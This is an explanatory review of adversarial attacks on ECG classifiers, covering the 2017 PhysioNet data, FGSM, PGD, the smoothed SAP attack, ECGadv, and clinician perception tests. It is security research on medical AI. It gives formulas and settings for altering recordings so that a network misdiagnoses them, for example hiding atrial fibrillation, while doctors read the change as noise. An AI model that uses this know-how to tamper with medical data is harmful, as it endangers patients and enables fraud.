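# Adversarial attacks on ECG and other physiological time-series classifiers, and adversarial distillation as a defence

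## What does an ECG classifier do, and what counts as an attack on it?

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a small, changing voltage, measured by electrodes on the skin. Doctors read ECGs to diagnose arrhythmias (disorders of the heart's rhythm) and other heart disease. An ECG classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the recording as a list of numbers and outputs one label from a fixed set, such as "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation". An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to the recording so that the classifier outputs a wrong label, although a cardiologist would still give the original one. Computer scientists described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013 and had shown it in ECG classifiers by 2019. The same definitions apply to networks that classify brain waves and other signals from the body.

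### The trace

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on the ECG trace. The P wave, which is small and rounded, appears as the electrical signal spreads through the atria, the heart's two upper chambers. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike with the R peak at its tip, follows as the signal reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers. The T wave, which is lower and broader, marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. The time from one R peak to the next is the R-R interval. *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) lists the signs of normal rhythm: a regular rate of 60 to 100 beats per minute, a normal P wave before every QRS complex, a constant interval between the two, and QRS complexes less than 100 milliseconds wide.

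In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting together. The P waves disappear, the baseline between beats turns wavy and erratic, and the R-R intervals become irregular. The condition affects 1–2% of the general population and is associated with a higher risk of stroke and heart failure, according to PhysioNet (2017), a public archive of physiological recordings. It is hard to detect in a short recording because episodes come and go, and many other arrhythmias also make the R-R intervals irregular. The missing P wave would be a better clue, but P waves are so small that noise easily hides them.

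### From heartbeats to numbers

A digital recorder measures the voltage at fixed intervals. At 300 measurements per second (300 Hz), a 30-second recording contains 9,000 values. The R peaks are 300 values apart at 60 beats per minute and 180 apart at 100 beats per minute, and a normal QRS complex spans fewer than 30. A physician looks at the shape and spacing of a few dozen beats, while the network computes with all 9,000 values, and an attacker with access to the file can slightly change every one of them.

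Most of the early attack experiments used recordings from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge of 2017, a public competition to detect atrial fibrillation. *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* (Clifford, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the 12,186 recordings, which the company AliveCor donated. Customers had made them at home by holding one electrode in each hand, which gives a single lead, meaning one view of the heart's voltage. The organisers published 8,528 recordings for training and kept 3,658 hidden for scoring. The public part contains 5,076 recordings of normal rhythm, 758 of atrial fibrillation, 2,415 of other rhythms (every other arrhythmia in one class) and 279 too noisy to read. Some papers give 5,154, 771, 2,557 and 46 instead, because they use the organisers' first set of labels for the same recordings.

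The recordings last from 9 to 61 seconds, so experimenters trim or pad them to a common length. Lam and colleagues kept the first 9,000 values and padded shorter recordings with zeros. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022) did much the same in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*.

The counts don't show how unreliable some of the labels are. Clifford and colleagues picked the 1,129 test recordings on which the best competing algorithms disagreed most and had eight experts relabel them. The experts' agreement was 0.245, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on typical recordings may be very different, since these were the hardest cases, but for some recordings "the label an expert would give" depends on the expert.

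Hospitals normally record twelve leads at once, and PTB-XL is the best-known public collection of such recordings. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of recent ECG models, lists it as a European set of 21,837 recordings with 71 diagnostic classes.

### The networks under attack

Two networks are frequent targets. One is the 13-layer convolutional network that Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues (2018) built in *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings*. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the recording and computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values at each position. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to longer patterns. After the last layer, the network averages each of its 64 filter outputs over the whole recording and computes the class scores from those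 averages.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network of this design and wrongly described it as the winner of the 2017 challenge. Goodfellow and colleagues designed it after the challenge to match the top entries, and they never ran it on the hidden test set. The official ranking, in PhysioNet's *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, lists four joint winners with a score of 0.83 and Goodfellow's team in joint ninth place with a different method. The network still performed respectably, with an accuracy of 0.88 on recordings that Han and colleagues had held back from training.

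The other regular target is a residual network with 34 layers. Residual networks contain shortcuts that carry the output of earlier layers past later ones, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues introduced the design in 2017 to classify 14 heart rhythms, but they published neither their data nor the trained model. Andreotti, Carr and colleagues, in *Comparing Feature-Based Classifiers and Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Arrhythmia*, rebuilt it for the challenge, cut it from about 13.5 million parameters to 1.5 million to fit the competition's file limit, and released the result publicly. It finished joint 25th, with a score of 0.79. Lam and colleagues say that its open release was a main reason for attacking it, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020) also attacked it in *ECGadv*. The founding experiments therefore covered only two decent networks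 and one set of handheld recordings, and claims about other networks or recordings need separate evidence.

By 2026, developers of the leading research models first pretrain a large network on a huge archive of ECGs, often by hiding parts of each recording and training the network to predict what is missing. They then adapt it to a particular diagnosis with far fewer labelled examples. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2026), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, compared eight such models, which take twelve leads, have between 3.8 and 97.2 million parameters and were pretrained on up to 10.7 million recordings. Three of the eight, including the smallest, consistently beat strong conventionally trained networks at interpreting adult ECGs. Researchers still use the 2017 recordings, and *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network*, from June 2026, trains and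 tests a new classifier on them.

### Confidence and scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

If the logits for normal, atrial fibrillation, other and noise are 4, 1, 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.83, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.02, so the network outputs "normal" with 83% confidence. Doubling all four logits raises the confidence to 98% without changing the ranking of the classes. Softmax computes confidence from the gaps between the logits and does not account for how often the network is right.

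Accuracy is the share of recordings that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading when the classes are as unequal as these. A program that labelled every recording "normal" would be 60% accurate on the public 2017 data without detecting a single arrhythmia. Researchers therefore also report the F1 score. For one class, this is twice the number of recordings that the classifier correctly assigns to the class, divided by the sum of the number that truly belong to it and the number that the classifier assigns to it. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the score. The challenge score is the average F1 over the normal, atrial fibrillation and other classes, and the always-normal program would get 0.25.

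Scores from different papers are not always directly comparable. Shao and colleagues average over all four classes, including noise, which would lower the same useless program's score to 0.19. Lam and colleagues report their victim model's "accuracy" as 79%, but that figure is its F1 score in the challenge.

### The two conditions

An altered recording is an adversarial example if the model's label changes and the expert's does not. Each condition needs some care in practice.

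An attack has to change the model's label from right to wrong, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't count. Lam and colleagues and Chen and colleagues therefore attacked only recordings that the network already classified correctly. Chen and colleagues had a pool of 6,081 such recordings.

The requirement that an expert's reading stay the same excludes trivial attacks. Swapping in the ECG of a patient who has atrial fibrillation can make a classifier output "atrial fibrillation", but a cardiologist would give the same diagnosis. Chen and colleagues add that ECGs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a system could detect the swap by checking the patient's earlier recordings. Adding enough static to hide the trace also fails, because an expert would then call it noise. To test the requirement properly, researchers show altered recordings to clinicians. Lam and colleagues count an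 attack as successful only if a physician puts the altered and original recordings in the same class while the model outputs the class the attacker wanted. Clinicians' time is scarce, so most experiments instead keep the perturbation (the difference between the altered signal and the original) small and assume that an expert's reading would not change.

This definition is harder to apply to newer uses of the ECG. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review from September 2026, discusses models that predict conditions doctors do not traditionally diagnose from an ECG, such as reduced ejection fraction, a sign of a weakly pumping heart. Because a cardiologist cannot confirm that the altered trace still shows the same ejection fraction, the experimenter can only argue that the patient's heart has not changed and that the trace looks the same.

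### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can use them to calculate the gradient. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each of the signal's 9,000 numbers would push the output towards a wrong class, and how strongly. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor gradients and has to learn from queries, submitting one signal to the model each time. If the model returns its class probabilities, the attacker can see how changes to the signal affect the model's confidence. In a hard-label attack, each query returns only the predicted class, and most small changes to the signal leave that class unchanged.

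An attacker who cannot query the model can still train a substitute network on similar recordings and use full knowledge of the substitute's parameters to craft adversarial examples. These examples may also work against the real target, which is called transfer.

Lam and colleagues consider the black-box setting far more practical for attacks on online services, which seems right when a company keeps its model secret. But some trained models are public. Andreotti and colleagues put their trained network online, and Al-Masud and colleagues could include published models in their comparison only if the pretrained weights were public. If a product is built on one of these models, an attacker can study a model closely related to the target.

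Attackers also have different goals, such as insurance fraud or sabotage. A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Untargeted attacks are easier because every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues used targeted attacks to turn atrial fibrillation into "normal", a mistake that could leave a patient at risk of stroke, but accepted any wrong label for the other classes. Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on all 12 combinations of true class and wrong class, as did Lam and colleagues.

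### How large is a perturbation?

Two measures of size are most common. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 9,000 dimensions. The L-infinity size is the largest single change.

If four neighbouring values in a recording are 0.10, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.30 millivolts, and an attacker changes them to 0.13, 0.16, 0.90 and 0.30, the perturbation is (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). Its L2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and its L-infinity size is 0.04.

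Han and colleagues limit the L-infinity size of the change, so the attack does as much damage as it can without moving any value by more than a fixed amount. Lam and colleagues instead start from a recording that already has the wrong label and shrink its L2 distance to the original. The two measures can give quite different figures for the same change to a long signal. For example, moving each of 9,000 values by 0.01 millivolts gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of about 0.95. Lam and colleagues also rescale every recording before they attack it, so their distances are not in millivolts.

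Neither the L2 nor the L-infinity size depends on the order of the changes, but the order strongly affects the shape of a curve. The perturbations (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, −0.025) and (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) have the same L2 size, 0.05, and the same L-infinity size, 0.025. The first adds a sawtooth to the trace, while the second raises the whole trace slightly without changing its shape. Chen and colleagues set out to capture this distinction with a smoothness metric, the variance of the differences between neighbouring points of the perturbation.

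## How can a change that a doctor would ignore flip the diagnosis?

In a white-box attack, the attacker can nudge all 9,000 values of a recording in the harmful direction at once. These nudges add up to a large change in the network's output, while the heartbeats stay where they were on the trace. Fooling an ECG network is easy, but doing it with a change that a cardiologist would disregard is harder, because the standard methods were developed for photographs and leave easily visible marks on a curve. Han et al. and Chen et al. found different ways to avoid these marks, and both groups then showed the results to people.

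### Following the gradient

During training, a loss function measures the network's error on a labelled recording. The loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, whereas a gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the recording to increase it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). (This is Ian Goodfellow, not the Goodfellow who designed the ECG network.) It takes a single step:

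x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here x is the recording, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each element of the gradient ∇ₓL is positive or negative, so every value in the recording moves up or down by exactly ε, the size limit.

Suppose the gradient at four neighbouring values is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01, −3) and ε is 0.01. FGSM changes the values by (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01), and the loss rises by about 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.01 + 3) = 0.037. The third value barely affects the loss, but changing it doesn't increase the perturbation's L-infinity size. If the loss were exactly linear in the recording, no other perturbation within the limit would raise it more. On images of handwritten digits, one such step made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the test set, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

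Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the recording moves, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient before each:

xᵢ = Clip(xᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵢ₋₁), y)))

The step size is α, and Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. Han and colleagues took 20 steps with ε set to 10 and α set to 1. They give no unit for ε, so a reader can't convert it to millivolts. They start from the unaltered recording, whereas PGD starts from a random point nearby, so their attack is strictly the older basic iterative method. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that researchers often treat the two as identical.

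### Why the result looks wrong on an ECG

With these settings, each step moves a value up or down by exactly 1. If the gradient at a point keeps its sign for ten steps, the change reaches the limit of 10 and stays there. Neighbouring points with the same sign all shift to 10 units above or below the original trace. Where the sign changes from one point to the next, the perturbation can drop from +10 to −10 in a three-hundredth of a second. On the plotted trace, this looks like a square wave laid over the heartbeats.

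The voltage on the skin adds up the activity of many heart cells firing in sequence, so a real ECG doesn't jump between levels but slopes, steeply in the QRS complex and gently elsewhere. Han and colleagues print a PGD trace and comment that a physician would probably recognise that it isn't a real ECG. FGSM traces look even less realistic because the attack changes every point by the maximum allowed amount. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) describes "nearly square waves" from FGSM on time series in general.

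The same changes would be less noticeable in a photograph. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with two lists of numbers between −1 and 1 that differ by 0.1 in a few places. The lists look almost alike when drawn as strips of grey, but plainly different when drawn as curves.

### Smoothing inside the attack

Han and colleagues' method, smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP), builds smoothing into the attack, so it searches for a perturbation that still raises the loss once smoothed. By contrast, running PGD and smoothing the perturbation afterwards would average each change with its neighbours, cancelling much of the point-to-point detail that raised the loss.

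To make the perturbation, the attacker starts with a list of adjustable numbers θ, one for each value in the recording. A Gaussian kernel then replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights add up to 1, and a neighbour at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). With σ = 1, a kernel that covers five points has the weights 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. It turns a sudden jump in θ from −10 to +10 into the sequence −10, −8.9, −4.0, 4.0, 8.9, 10.

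SAP uses five kernels and averages their outputs:

x_adv(θ) = x + ⅕ · (θ ⊛ K₁ + θ ⊛ K₂ + θ ⊛ K₃ + θ ⊛ K₄ + θ ⊛ K₅)

The symbol ⊛ stands for the sliding weighted average. The kernels cover 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 points, with σ equal to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 values per second, the narrowest spans about 17 milliseconds and the widest about 63. Together they smooth the 20-unit jump into a slope on which neighbouring points differ by at most 3.3 units.

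The attacker then runs PGD on θ instead of on the recording:

θᵢ = Clip(θᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇_θ L(f(x_adv(θᵢ₋₁)), y)))

At each step the attacker smooths θ, adds the result to the recording, passes the sum through the network and calculates how each element of θ affects the loss. Because of the smoothing, each element influences up to 19 neighbouring values of the recording, so its gradient is a weighted average of theirs. An element moves up only if raising that whole stretch of the trace raises the loss. Clip keeps θ between −10 and 10, and the smoothed perturbation stays within the same limits because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged. Han and colleagues start θ from the perturbation that 20 steps of ordinary PGD produce, then take another 40 steps.

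Even a smooth curve may be one that no heart could produce. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) reused the five kernels to make training examples for a model that detects weak pumping in children's hearts. They write that changing the raw signal often gives physiologically implausible waveforms, so they prefer to alter the recording indirectly. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the ECG into a short code and rebuilds a trace from it. They perturb the code before the trace is rebuilt, and the result should resemble the ECGs on which the autoencoder was trained.

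### How often SAP works

Han and colleagues attacked about 850 of the 2017 recordings, the tenth that they had kept out of training. SAP changed the label on 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly. In the examples they print, the network's confidence is 99% or 100% for its correct diagnosis of the original and 100% for its wrong diagnosis of the altered trace.

These figures come from the 2019 preprint, a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. The 74% covers all four classes, but Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), a news report on the published version, wrongly describes it as the share of normal recordings that the network took for atrial fibrillation.

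SAP has since worked on hospital recordings too. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) ran it against an 18-layer residual network trained on PTB-XL, the twelve-lead collection, and the network's F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.532. This extends the finding to a different network and kind of recording, although Jia and Liao relied on the smoothing to keep the diagnosis intact and did not ask clinicians to read the altered traces. Few cardiovascular studies test their models in adversarial settings, according to the 2026 review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*.

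Han and colleagues tested in three ways whether an adversarial example is an isolated combination of 9,000 numbers that would stop working after the slightest change.

They first added random noise to an adversarial trace, smoothed the perturbation again with the same kernels and clipped it to the limit. They made 1,000 variants of one trace this way, and the network misclassified all of them. Across all the test recordings that they had successfully attacked, adding noise still left an adversarial example in 87.6% of cases. The noise had a standard deviation of 5, against a limit of 10 for the perturbation, but smoothing averages neighbouring points, which shrinks independent noise. It reduced the standard deviation to about 1.5, according to a calculation with the five kernels.

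Next they spliced pairs of these variants at a point where their curves crossed, joining the left part of one to the right part of the other. The network also misclassified all the spliced traces.

For the third test, they plotted the 1,000 variants together, which gave a band around the original trace. At each time step they drew a random value between the band's lower and upper edges, then smoothed the resulting perturbation. Another 1,000 traces made this way also fooled the network. Han and colleagues conclude that all smooth signals in the band are adversarial, but the test doesn't establish this. Smoothing averages many independent draws, so the new traces stay near the middle of the band and seldom approach its edges.

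For this network, at least, a successful attack is surrounded by a region of similar traces that also work, so it isn't a fluke, and an attacker doesn't need to reproduce the perturbation exactly. The tests don't measure how common such regions are near an unaltered ECG, because every variant started from an attack that had already succeeded.

### Shrinking the change instead of capping it

Chen and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. Where SAP caps the change, *ECGadv* fixes the damage, a chosen wrong class t, and searches for the least noticeable change that achieves it. In its attack on stored recordings, the attacker minimises

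D(x, x_adv) + c · f(x_adv)

where D measures how different the two traces look and c sets the balance between the terms. The second term is

f(x_adv) = max(0, largest logit among the other classes − logit of class t)

If a recording has logits of 4 for normal, 1 for atrial fibrillation, 2 for other and 0 for noise, and the target is atrial fibrillation, then f is 4 − 1 = 3. This value falls as the gap between those two logits narrows, and reaches zero when they are equal. After that, more confidence in the wrong class doesn't lower f any further, so the rest of the search can be used to make the change less visible. Chen and colleagues took this term from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack on image classifiers.

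The attack uses a different D, the measure of how far the altered signal is from the original. Image attacks generally use the L2 distance or a related measure, whereas studies of how people compare curves favour dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one curve along the time axis to match the other. But a gradient attack needs a measure with a usable gradient, and the version of time warping that has one is slow. It took 12.28 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for L2, and a single adversarial example requires hundreds of steps.

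The smoothness metric is as fast as the L2 size. For a perturbation δ, it is

d(δ) = var(δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁)

For the sawtooth (0.025, −0.025, 0.025, −0.025), the successive differences are −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, so the metric, which is their variance, is 0.0022. The level shift (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) has the same L2 size, but its differences are all zero, so the metric is zero.

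A score of zero means that the perturbation changes by the same amount at each step. Chen and colleagues write that it means the perturbation is a constant, but the ramp (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) also scores zero, because its three differences are equal and so their variance is zero. A perturbation that steadily tilts the whole trace would therefore count as perfectly smooth. The metric doesn't limit size either, since a level shift of any height scores zero. The attack restrains this by keeping the mean of the altered recording at 0 and the variance at 1, which rules out a simple shift, and in one version Chen and colleagues also add a small penalty on the perturbation's squared L2 size.

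A smooth change to an ECG can also alter the correct diagnosis. Atrial fibrillation lacks P waves, so if an attack added small, rounded bumps before every QRS complex, they could pass for P waves, and a cardiologist might reasonably change the reading. Only people who read ECGs can judge whether a given attack has avoided this.

The attack almost never failed against the 34-layer network. Chen and colleagues took 360 recordings each of normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and other rhythms, plus 220 noisy recordings, and tried to get each one classified as each of the three wrong classes. This gave 3,900 attacks for each measure of the change to the signal. One attack failed with the smoothness measure, and 31 failed with the L2 measure, most of them attempts to get an arrhythmia classified as "normal". No attacks failed when the two measures were combined.

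These results are higher than Han and colleagues' 74%, but that doesn't make *ECGadv* the better attack, because the two groups attacked different networks. *ECGadv* also sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so its search can use a larger change when a smaller one fails, which makes a success rate near 100% less surprising. The attack's value depends heavily on how the altered traces look to people.

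### Would a doctor read it the same way?

Han and colleagues showed two clinicians 250 pairs of ECGs, each an original and its SAP version, and asked whether both ECGs in a pair belonged to the same class. One clinician was a board-certified medicine specialist and the other specialized in cardiac electrophysiology, the study of the heart's electrical system. On average, the clinicians answered yes for 246.5 pairs, or 98.6%.

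This is good evidence that SAP preserves the heartbeat's overall appearance. It is weaker evidence about diagnosis, because a reader who sees two nearly identical traces side by side can answer "same class" without working out which class it is, even if both are hard to read.

In a harder test, Chen and colleagues picked 12 original traces (six normal, three with atrial fibrillation and three with other rhythms) and made three altered versions of each, one using the L2 size, one using the smoothness metric and one using both. They shuffled the 48 traces and asked three cardiologists to classify them. Each cardiologist gave every altered trace the same label as its original. The cardiologists disagreed with the database's labels only over one original with atrial fibrillation, which one of them labelled as another rhythm.

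The test used only 12 recordings. If an attack changed the cardiologists' reading in one case out of five, a sample that small would still show no change about 7% of the time. An unchanged diagnosis is also an undemanding standard. The cardiologists also kept their diagnosis on traces made using the L2 measure of size, which Chen and colleagues say produces rows of small consecutive peaks that are almost impossible in a heart rhythm. The cardiologists noticed changes but attributed them to the recording instrument. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the changes fell in the low stretches between the peaks, while the cardiologists judged the rhythm by the intervals from peak to peak.

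A trace therefore still counts as an adversarial example if a doctor sees the perturbation but ignores it. That is enough for an attacker when a program screens the recordings and a doctor only glances at a few, because a little apparent instrument noise will go unquestioned. It may not be enough for a fraudster whose recordings an insurer inspects for tampering.

The same mismatch between doctors and networks can cause problems without an attacker. *ECGGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting ECGs by hiding digital watermarks in them, warns that a watermark that is very faint compared with the signal can still alter the features a classifier uses, because these often differ from the ones cardiologists look for.

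### Can anyone see the change?

Han and colleagues also tested whether the changes were visible. They gave the same two clinicians 100 pairs of original and PGD traces and 100 pairs of original and SAP traces, and asked them to pick the original in each pair. The clinicians were right on 95% of the PGD pairs and 62% of the SAP pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose a clinician sees the difference in some pairs and guesses on the rest. To score 95%, the clinician must see it in 90 pairs out of 100 and guess right on half of the other 10. To score 62%, the clinician needs to see it in only 24, because guesses on the other 76 add 38 correct answers. By this estimate, smoothing hid most of the perturbations but not all of them.

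The electrophysiologist scored 65% on the SAP pairs and the other specialist 59%. Random guessing would get at least 59 out of 100 right about once in 23 attempts, so luck could explain the lower score. It would get at least 65 right less than once in 500 attempts. The preprint's phrase "indistinguishable to cardiologists" is therefore too strong for its data, because the participant with the most relevant training could sometimes tell the paired ECGs apart.

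Doctors would probably detect altered traces less often in ordinary practice than the clinicians did in this test. The clinicians saw the original beside the altered trace and knew that one of the two was false, while a doctor who opens a single recording has no original to compare it with and no warning that it might be false.

For their largest study, Chen and colleagues hired 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw an original trace and two altered versions, each made with a different measure, and chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set. The majority chose the version made with the smoothness metric over the one made with L2 size in 81.34% of 600 comparisons, and over the one that combined both measures in 59.67%.

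That result shows which of the three measures gives the closest match to an untrained eye. It doesn't show that the winning version is hard to notice, because participants had to pick one even if they saw both changes clearly. They also didn't know which details of an ECG matter. The 81% and Han and colleagues' 62% therefore measure different things, and a high score favours the attack in the first case but counts against it in the second.

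*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* disputes the idea that smoother perturbations are less visible. It uses only rapid oscillations, arguing that the human eye notices these less than broad steps. It concentrates the change in the short segments that best distinguish the classes and leaves the rest of the series nearly untouched. Like the smooth attacks, it avoids the square waves of FGSM. The evidence from human readers suggests that smooth changes to an ECG are less visible than square waves or the small peaks that the L2 size allows. However, neither Han and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues showed their readers brief, rapid oscillations, which might well pass for muscle noise on a handheld recording.

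## Why are models of physiological signals so easily fooled, and so confident when wrong?

A network can fail because thousands of tiny changes to its input add up, because it relies on patterns that cardiologists don't look at, or because its output changes too steeply around real recordings. These explanations overlap, and one network can have all three weaknesses. Researchers developed the explanations mainly by studying photographs, and only some have direct support from ECGs.

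### Thousands of small pushes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each value of the recording by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Suppose such a classifier chooses between "normal" and "atrial fibrillation" from 9,000 values. Each weight is either +1/√9000 or −1/√9000, about 0.01 in size, and the weighted sum gives the difference between the two logits. For one normal recording the difference is 2 in favour of "normal", which softmax turns into 88% confidence. An attacker now moves every value by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change shifts the difference by only 0.0005, but all 9,000 push the same way:

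9,000 × 0.05 × 1/√9000 = 0.05 × √9000 ≈ 4.74

The difference falls from 2 to −2.74, and the classifier now outputs "atrial fibrillation" with 94% confidence.

Random noise of the same size has little effect. If each value moves up or down with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is 0.05. The aligned change is 95 times as effective, and this advantage grows with the square root of the recording's length. Random noise would flip this label only in a 40-standard-deviation event, while the attacker could flip it by moving each value by just over 0.021.

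The linear explanation predicts that very simple models should fail too, and they do. Goodfellow and colleagues' softmax classifier for handwritten digits, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

The best evidence from ECGs comes from Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They start from the fact that a network built from standard layers is exactly linear in a small region around each recording. Within that region, the logit z of the correct class has its own list of weights w, and a perturbation that moves no value by more than ε can change z by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, written ‖w‖₁. Ma and Liang therefore use the ratio

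R = ‖w‖₁ · ε / |z|

as a measure of vulnerability. Applied to the logit difference in the example above, it gives 94.9 × 0.05 / 2 = 2.4, and anything above 1 means that the attack can wipe out the classifier's lead. They added a penalty on R to the training loss and tested the networks on two public collections, MIT-BIH, which contains recordings from 47 people, and CPSC2018, from a Chinese competition. The penalty made the networks substantially more robust, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered ECGs. Because Ma and Liang deliberately reduced the suspected cause and the vulnerability fell, this is stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

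The perturbation sizes they tested also fit the linear explanation. They tested perturbations of up to 0.1 on MIT-BIH, where each input is a single heartbeat of 187 values, but only up to 0.01 on the CPSC2018 recordings, which they padded to 33,792 values. The two tasks and networks also differ in other ways, so input length may not be the only reason for the smaller limit.

Still, ‖w‖₁ can be large because many weights are moderate or because a few are huge. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* suggests that the huge ones matter a good deal, since its attack concentrates on short segments yet performs about as well as leading attacks on the whole series. If the weights were all equal, as in the example, changing only a tenth of the values would shift the logit difference by 0.47, which is far too little. Trained networks must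 therefore be much more sensitive in some stretches of a signal than in others.

### Why smoothing costs the attacker something

How much smoothing weakens a perturbation depends on how quickly the network's weights change sign along the trace. If the 9,000 weights alternate in sign from one value to the next, the best perturbation alternates between +0.05 and −0.05. The narrowest of SAP's five smoothing kernels shrinks those values to about ±0.001, so the shift in the logit difference falls from 4.74 to 0.11. If the weights instead keep the same sign for 50 values at a time, about a sixth of a second, the same kernel only rounds the perturbation's corners and leaves a shift of about 4.6.

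Trained networks seem to lie between these extremes. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, attacked five kinds of network on 128 datasets from healthcare, finance, engineering and other fields. They ran one attack twice, the second time with a penalty on the slow components of the perturbation. The penalised version succeeded slightly more often against all five networks, with changes 30–44% smaller by L2 distance. Fast wiggles can evidently fool these networks with smaller changes than slow ones. But SAP's smooth changes fooled their target network most of the time, so it must also have responded strongly to slower patterns.

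Li and colleagues go further and conclude that networks using a signal's overall shape resist attack better than those using local detail. Their own results only partly support this. The penalised attack succeeded 65% of the time against TS2V, which they present as the resistant network, and 59% of the time against MACNN, which they count among the lighter models.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that attacks on ordinary photo classifiers do their damage through medium and high frequencies, while attacks on classifiers trained on adversarial examples do it through low and medium frequencies. If ECG networks behave the same way, training them against jagged attacks could leave them vulnerable to smooth ones.

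### Patterns that a cardiologist never uses

The linear explanation accounts for how small changes can have large effects, but not for why training produces weights that a cardiologist would find strange. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the strange weights are useful. It defines a feature as any pattern in the data that helps predict the label. A feature is robust if it still predicts the correct label after the worst perturbation within the size limit. Non-robust features also predict well on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can make them predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features.

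In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly until a network classified it as some other class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture that plainly showed a cat might now be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones, and it classified many of them correctly. The new network could have learned to recognise dogs only from the slight changes, so those changes must contain patterns that real dog pictures share.

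Han and colleagues give a similar reason for the gap between cardiologists and ECG networks. Clinicians use coarse features, such as the R-R interval and the shape of the P wave, which small perturbations barely affect. At 300 values per second, lengthening an R-R interval by a fifth of a second means moving a tall spike 60 places along the trace, which a perturbation can't do if it can only move each value slightly up or down. The P wave is a weaker example because it is so small. This explanation is Han and colleagues' interpretation, and they did not test which features their network used.

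Jia and Liao came closer to testing whether reliance on artefacts makes networks easy to fool, using the twelve-lead PTB-XL recordings. They used a method that highlights the parts of an input with the most influence on the output, and found that an ordinary network often relied on rapid artefacts outside the QRS complex. Using a mask to restrict the network to the P, QRS and T waves barely changed its F1 score under the SAP attack, which was 0.533 with the mask and 0.532 without it. The attack evidently works just as well inside the waves that cardiologists read.

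This negative result fits a refinement of the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than artefacts of the dataset. The ECG equivalent might be a slight notch or a change of slope within a P wave. Nobody appears to have repeated the relabelling experiment on ECGs, although it needs only a dataset and a standard attack.

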